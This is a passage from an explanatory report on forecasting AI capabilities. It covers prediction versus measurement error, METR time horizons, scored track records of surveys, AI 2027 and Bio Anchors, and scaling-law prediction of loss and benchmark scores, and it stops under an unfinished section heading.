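# Tracking the gap between predicted and actual AI capabilities, and the case for publishing predictions

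## What is compared when a predicted capability is set against an actual one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with outside forecasters, try to predict what the developers' next models will be able to do. A capability prediction is a dated statement, ideally with probabilities, of what a future model will be able to do. Once the model exists, anyone with access can compare the prediction with the model's actual abilities, and the difference is the prediction gap. The gap is hard to measure because testers can't observe a model's abilities directly. They observe scores, which depend on the test, how hard the testers tried and which models they could access.

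### How developers make a large model

The developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first pretrains it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. This post-training may include finetuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each success makes similar behaviour more likely. In use, the model often runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. A model working this way is called an agent. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as creating latent abilities and the later steps as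 ways of bringing out chosen ones.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI publishes this quantity as log-perplexity. On the company's own code, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to computing power, data or model size, can be used to predict the loss before training. But the predicted loss is only a partial guide to what a model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart. He credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning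 greatly increases what a model can do without changing its loss.

### Capabilities and the tests for them

A capability is what a model can do on a stated kind of task when testers make a reasonable effort to bring the ability out. That effort, called elicitation, covers prompting, tools, extra training and computing time, and it can matter more than the choice of model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a computer security benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. A different team then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. A forecaster who had predicted 50% would have looked far too optimistic after the first result and too cautious after the second, although the model had not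 changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, and the research organisation Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. Saturation is a problem for forecasters as well as testers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast how models some years off will score on a test hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has built that test yet.

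Researchers have developed measures meant to outlast any single benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the best known of these, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the models' successes.

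The hours in a time horizon describe how difficult the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Anyone predicting a horizon of "16 hours" therefore needs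 to specify which tasks the hours refer to.

A capability index combines many tests into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. An ECI value has no meaning on its own, so Epoch AI, which compares the index to an IQ test, advises readers to look at differences between models.

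Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds many private benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, says that scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable because too few tests link the internal data to the public data. Only Anthropic can therefore check a prediction made in AECI points.

### Near-term predictions and other forecasts

The predictions considered here are about what models will be able to do on stated tasks over the next months or perhaps two years. The AI Digest's survey for 2025, whose results Epoch AI helped to analyse, collected such predictions from outsiders.

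Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ from forecasts of specific capabilities, though people often infer one from the other. Second Thoughts complains that many readers took METR's 2025 trend line to mean AGI within five years, even though the underlying tasks were tidy, self-contained and mostly technical. To get an AGI date from such a trend, a forecaster has to assume how the trend will behave far outside the data. The date can depend heavily on that assumption. According to METR's author, one parameter in a well-known model of AI timelines, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

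Social effects are even further removed from measured capability. A model could match a capability prediction exactly while employment hardly changed. METR warns that an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score.

Forecasting a future model also differs from evaluating an existing one. Barnett and Thiergart note that an evaluator can interact with an existing model, whereas a forecaster has to infer a future model's abilities from those of its predecessors. Even so, tests establish only lower bounds on a model's abilities. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool. One good demonstration can therefore confirm a prediction that a model will be able to do something, but repeated failures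 cannot confirm a prediction that it will not.

### The path from prediction to comparison

Suppose a developer's researchers predict in January that the model they will train that spring will have a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. Several steps separate that prediction from a public judgment of its accuracy, and information can be lost at each one.

A predicted capability can't be properly compared with an actual one if the researchers don't publish the predicted number, or if they leave out the tasks, the elicitation or the date. Public predictions often lack such details. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but admits to not knowing what they will be. The threshold is specific, but the prediction has no resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. Without them, it is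 hard to see what result would count against the prediction.

Then the developer trains the model and begins to use it. A model that the developer has trained but not released is an internal model, and it can remain one for months. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR described in November 2026, the oldest of which had finished training in July. If a forecaster had predicted some ability by August, and the July model had it, the prediction would have come true on time but looked false to everyone outside the company.

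Outsiders sometimes get access to companies' internal models, but they can't always publish everything they learn. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could share their main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others to go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, McCandlish says that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside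 the leading companies.

Many forecasts are conditional, for example on a given amount of computing power for training, and a model's release does not always reveal whether the condition was met. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 selected models and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones (those whose developers do not publish the model itself), including every closed model in the sample from 2026. An outsider who knew how those 19 models scored still could not tell whether a condition on training compute had been met.

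Outside testing takes time and leaves gaps. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, often has to restart runs, and does not promise to cover every release. As of the May 2026 update, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR survey, also covers public models.

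The test may have changed by the time of the comparison. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, included a prediction about OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use that has since been replaced by a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* compares the prediction with a result on the new version and finds that the result came one month late and fell three percentage points short, which the article calls remarkably accurate. The same article reports that switching versions raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 28% to 36% and lowered that of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%. The prediction may well have been good, but because these shifts are larger than the three-point miss, the comparison cannot establish that it was accurate to within three points.

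### Forecast error and measurement error

Return to the invented prediction of 16 hours. Say that the model's true time horizon is 8 hours, meaning the value that a very large and fair sample of such tasks, with reasonable elicitation, would give. The outside test happens to read high and gives 12. Anyone who compares the published reading with the prediction gets 12/16, or 0.75, and concludes that the model reached three quarters of what the forecaster expected. In fact it reached half. The observed ratio is a product of two others:

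measured / predicted = (measured / true) × (true / predicted)

0.75 = 1.5 × 0.5

The factor of 1.5 is measurement error and the factor of 0.5 is forecast error. The two partly cancel here, so the forecast looks more accurate than it was. Because nobody can observe the true value, other combinations of the two errors could have produced the same published numbers.

| Predicted | True | Measured | Measurement error | Forecast error | Observed ratio |
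|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 16 hours | 16 hours | 12 hours | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 16 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The forecaster was far too high in the top row, exactly right in the middle one and too low in the last. A measurement error of a factor of 1.5 is ordinary. METR's author puts the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, so a reading of 12 hours could mean anything from 6 to 24, a range that covers every row of the table. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so predictions of 2 hours and of 20 hours would both have been compatible with the result. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

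Some of this error is random and some is built into the test. Costa writes a score as Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε, where θ is the underlying ability, p the prompting and tools, r the computing budget for the test, j the method of judging answers, and ε random noise. The function h represents the particular version of the benchmark, which turns ability into a score. More test runs shrink ε but don't correct a weak scaffold or a flawed set of human timings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the timings as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

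The same analysis found the pace of progress much more robust than the level, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every variation. The invented case shows why. If the previous model had a true horizon of 4 hours and a reading of 6, inflated by the same factor of 1.5, then the readings rise from 6 to 12 hours and the true values from 4 to 8. Both double, so the shared error cancels. If the forecaster predicted a fourfold rise, the forecast error correctly comes out as 0.5.

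Predictions of growth from one model to the next are therefore easier to check than predictions of a level, provided that the same test measures both models with equal error. Even then, two increases by the same multiple may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The assumption of equal error is weakest for the newest models because they come closest to saturating the test, which METR's author notes is why the error bars have widened.

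## How accurate have outside forecasts of AI progress been?

Few people outside the developers have published AI forecasts with numbers and dates that anyone could later score. Among those who did, people who followed AI closely predicted benchmark scores one year ahead fairly accurately, but their forecasts of company revenue were far too low. Experts and professional forecasters looking several years ahead mostly underestimated what models would be able to do.

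### One-year forecasts for 2025

The most detailed short-range record comes from a survey that asked people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, according to Epoch AI, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

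Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs in Python software, Cybench uses tasks from professional security competitions, OSWorld uses simple computer chores, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. Other questions covered revenue, public opinion and risk.

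| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

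The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. For Cybench, the median forecast was a rise of 27 points, but the actual rise was 47. Epoch AI found that many of the respondents who explained their forecasts expected developers to withhold high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known result was 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to nearly 13 points.

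SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents had argued that developers work hard to raise this score and that scores tend to keep climbing quickly once they start to. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and has no firm explanation for the shortfall.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median combines two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above. The later group started from OpenAI's own 24% result, which was higher than the score of at most about 19% that Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured for o3.

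About a third of the respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often they were right, about 80% of the ranges would contain the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% did, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is encouraging, but everyone was predicting the same five numbers, so one surprise could make many ranges miss together. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

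Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8 times, so even a tripling from the correct base, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low.

Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the level for models acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The average probability was 52%, so these forecasts were little better than a coin toss. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't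 be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on one-year forecasts as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive.

The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. It closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The questions cover the whole year, but some forecasters already consider their own 2026 forecasts too low. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her January forecast of the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

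### Experts and superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

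Four of the tournament's questions concerned AI. Three were about standard tests of language models at the time: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI system did so in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual results.

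| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI questions, and the superforecasters' were much lower. But over the full set of questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters who expect little change tend to be accurate in fields that change slowly. The superforecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

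Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. A forecast of AI capabilities therefore needs to be compared with a simple extrapolation before the forecaster gets much credit.

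Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its early forecasts also tend to be too low. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an increase of more than four fifths of the rise the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

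The panellists were partly guessing how METR would score a model that already existed, so their error was not simply a failure to foresee progress. The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of the model to 24 February and its release to 7 April.

LEAP's *Wave 2* survey, from August and September 2025, also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding what Quanta Magazine calls a long-sought singularity, a point at which a fluid begins to flow infinitely fast. The solution built on a strategy from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

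Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one such event does not prove the panel was miscalibrated. The reasons for the low forecasts are more informative. Some panellists argued that AI of the current kind could not do creative mathematics at this level, and they were wrong. Others pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which would rule out 2027 whatever the models could do. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter terms, requiring an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that settled LEAP's question might not settle this one. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

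### AI 2027

*AI 2027* has been graded more closely than any other detailed scenario. The AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The scenario describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027, when AI takes over all coding at a leading company and soon becomes superintelligent.

AI 2027's authors grade their scenario by pace. A pace of 1 means that events are on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. Pace can give a different impression from the length of the delay. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and described progress as roughly one month behind. But the scenario was published in early April, so changes due in about four months took about five, a pace of roughly 0.8.

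AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project averaged by category so that computing power, which grew mostly on schedule and accounted for seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

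| Milestone | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | Late: the best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Late: reached by October |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | Slightly early: about $20 billion |
| AI finds serious software flaws on its own | Early 2027 | About a year early: Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |
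| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | Wrong: 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Size of the largest training run | Large growth | Unclear: companies do not publish the figures |

The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which forecast curve it is measured against. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. It is fairer to grade the forecast against the published curve, since that was the only one readers saw in 2025.

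In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The increase may partly reflect faster progress, but the team had also removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the late one on SWE-bench Verified, so the two estimates cover different sets of predictions. The team's largest error was on public concern about AI, which rose much less in their chosen survey than predicted. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forum copy of the post, objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One of the authors agreed that, other things being equal, readers should trust the survey over the team's impressions.

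*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by an outsider who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 were untestable or only beginning to emerge. Counting the first three groups as successes gives a rate of 51% across all 53 predictions, or 87% across the 31 with a clear status. The tracker's author concludes that most capability predictions are running late while those about security and government are early. Only four predictions are labeled "behind", so the count is weak support for the claim about capabilities. The tracker also uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as a reference point, so the two assessments overlap.

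### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, an influential forecast of when AI would match people, gave a median date in the early 2050s. That date now looks decades too late, even though the report got most of its inputs about right. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes, Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs and how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power, then projected when a developer could afford that training. Her projection used effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it.

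Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with what happened between 2020 and 2025, drawing on a report card by John Crox. Cotra came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centres. She was far off on algorithmic progress, the yearly improvement in training methods. She assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but the later estimate is 200% a year, which means it triples annually.

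Because these factors multiply every year, such an error moves the date a long way. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to close a gap of size G is

years = log G / log g

If computing power grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as it did in Crox's figures, the time needed to close a hypothetical millionfold gap in effective compute depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress contributes a factor of 1.3 a year, effective compute grows about 4.7-fold a year and the gap closes in 9 years. If it contributes a factor of 3, effective compute grows almost 11-fold a year and the gap closes in under 6 years.

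Cotra's main source for the low number was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She expected slower progress on broader abilities than on a narrow test, so she adjusted the figure down. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, than on easy ones such as the old image test, so she should have adjusted it up. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

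Nobody can formally score the predicted date until such an AI exists. Astral Codex Ten says the 2050s are no longer plausible, and Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. But the median LEAP expert in spring 2026 still expected AGI around 2050, under a demanding definition.

### The direction of the errors

The forecasts in these records erred in both directions. Experts and superforecasters underestimated test scores in 2022 and again in early 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, were close overall, while *AI 2027* predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress because of the 2022 results would have increased the error on SWE-bench Verified.

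Individual forecasters have also revised their expectations in both directions. During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for major milestones later, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar reversal, from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting decidedly faster progress. These forecasters have also faced fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests, because a single development, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can raise scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, and anyone who missed it is then wrong on all three.

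Forecast errors are more consistent outside the benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated revenue, by almost half in the AI Digest survey and by a little in *AI 2027*. Cotra scored her own survey answers for Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Both the survey and *AI 2027* overestimated public concern. Revenue is a sign of use and grew faster than almost anyone expected, so it would be wrong to conclude that forecasters exaggerate what AI can do and overlook how slowly people adopt it.

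Few forecasts of broader AI adoption can be scored yet. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster expects AI capabilities to grow faster than they are put to use, and local regulation to slow the spread of driverless cars. LEAP's experts expect AI to feature in about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine by 2030, up from 3% in 2022. None of these forecasts has come due. The *AI 2027* team has graded its prediction of how much AI speeds up software research and found progress behind schedule, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting point.

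### Which forecasts people remember

People tend to hear about old forecasts because they turned out well. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could mistake the post for a slightly garbled history of the following years. That is impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and few people now read the posts that turned out badly. A success found this way is therefore weaker evidence of skill than one from a forecaster chosen in advance.

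A complete list avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the forecasters graded themselves, and a 48% hit rate means little unless we know how bold the forecasts were, since anyone can raise a hit rate by making safer predictions. Scorecards made by others have gaps too. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year grading of the essay of that name, could not reach a verdict on four of the essay's eight major predictions.

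The AI Digest survey is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill, because everyone answered the same questions before the results were known. According to the AI Futures Project, he came 41st out of 413. He came eighth among the 138 people who, like him, answered before OpenAI announced o3.

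## Can developers predict a model's abilities before training it?

Developers can predict a base model's loss before training it, often to within a few percent. Test scores are harder to predict, but researchers have done so to within a few percentage points when smaller models could already do part of the task and little changed except the scale. When small models fail a task completely, forecasters can't extrapolate from their scores.

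### Predicting the loss

The developer starts by training a series of small models on the same mixture of data as the planned large one, each with more computing power than the last. Researchers call this computing power compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer measures each model's loss, then fits a curve through the results, usually of this form:

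L = L∞ + aC^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is never fully predictable. The other term, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. The developer predicts the large model's loss by putting the planned compute into the fitted formula.

Suppose L∞ is 0.50 and each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.8, so that it falls from 0.50 to 0.40 to 0.32. Then b is about 0.097, and the total loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90 to 0.82.

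In practice the developer doesn't know L∞ and has to estimate it from the same small runs. Losses of 1.00 and 0.90 would also fit an L∞ of 0.40 or 0.60. For a model with ten times more compute, those two values give almost the same predicted loss, 0.817 and 0.825. For a model with 10,000 times more, they give 0.641 and 0.695. More small runs narrow the range, but a long extrapolation is still less reliable than a short one.

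*Skaling* (2026) gives an idea of how large the errors usually are. It compares several formulas by fitting each to low-compute training runs and predicting the loss of 112 high-compute ones. The best general formula missed by 0.60% on average. The widely used Chinchilla formula, which has one term for model size and another for the amount of training data, missed by about 2.3%, or 3.9 times as much.

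The small runs also need well-chosen settings, such as how strongly the model changes at each step, because bad settings raise the loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but predicted the larger model's loss poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings. About 8% of random settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

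Details like these once misled developers. As Lourie and colleagues recount, an influential 2020 study concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than training data. Developers followed this advice and trained several large models on too little data. A 2022 study found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, and later work traced the disagreement to choices of method that matter most in small models.

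### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of this method on a leading model. Tuning a run of that size by trial and error was too expensive, so OpenAI needed to predict how it would turn out. Its researchers fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, the same kind of text as in the loss record the company published in 2026. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using its partial results, and it was very accurate.

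The researchers also predicted scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem they estimated the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. They then averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted this formula, in which α and k are positive constants:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

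The logarithm makes early progress visible. A model whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 1% still fails nearly every time, but on this measure it has improved as much as a model whose rate rises from 10% to 100%.

Even so, the formula works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

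This prediction succeeded over a very long extrapolation, but its scope was narrow. The report contains no prediction for the hardest problems, where a new ability would be most noticeable, or for GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67%. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

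### Fitting scores directly to compute

Researchers predict test scores from compute in three main ways. They can fit the scores directly to compute, predict the model's loss on the task and use that to predict the score, or compare many models that other people have already trained.

The direct fit long had a reputation for being unreliable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, challenged that view with a simple formula:

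−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If one model scores 10% and another with ten times the compute scores 30%, the formula gives 53% after another tenfold increase in compute and 72% after one more. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. After fitting the formula to the runs that used less compute, they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. Errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school math problems). On the coding benchmark LBPP, scores were so low that an error of 1.5 points amounted to 13% of the score.

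An extrapolation of 6.7 times is far shorter than OpenAI's 1,000 times. The researchers also excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance because those results were too noisy. The fitted curves depend on the training data as well. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to about chance.

Less drastic changes to training can also make predictions unreliable. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources, changing only the proportions of the data. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on some benchmarks. A developer who changes the data mixture between the small runs and the large one therefore can't rely on the curve fitted to the small runs.

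### Going through the loss on a task

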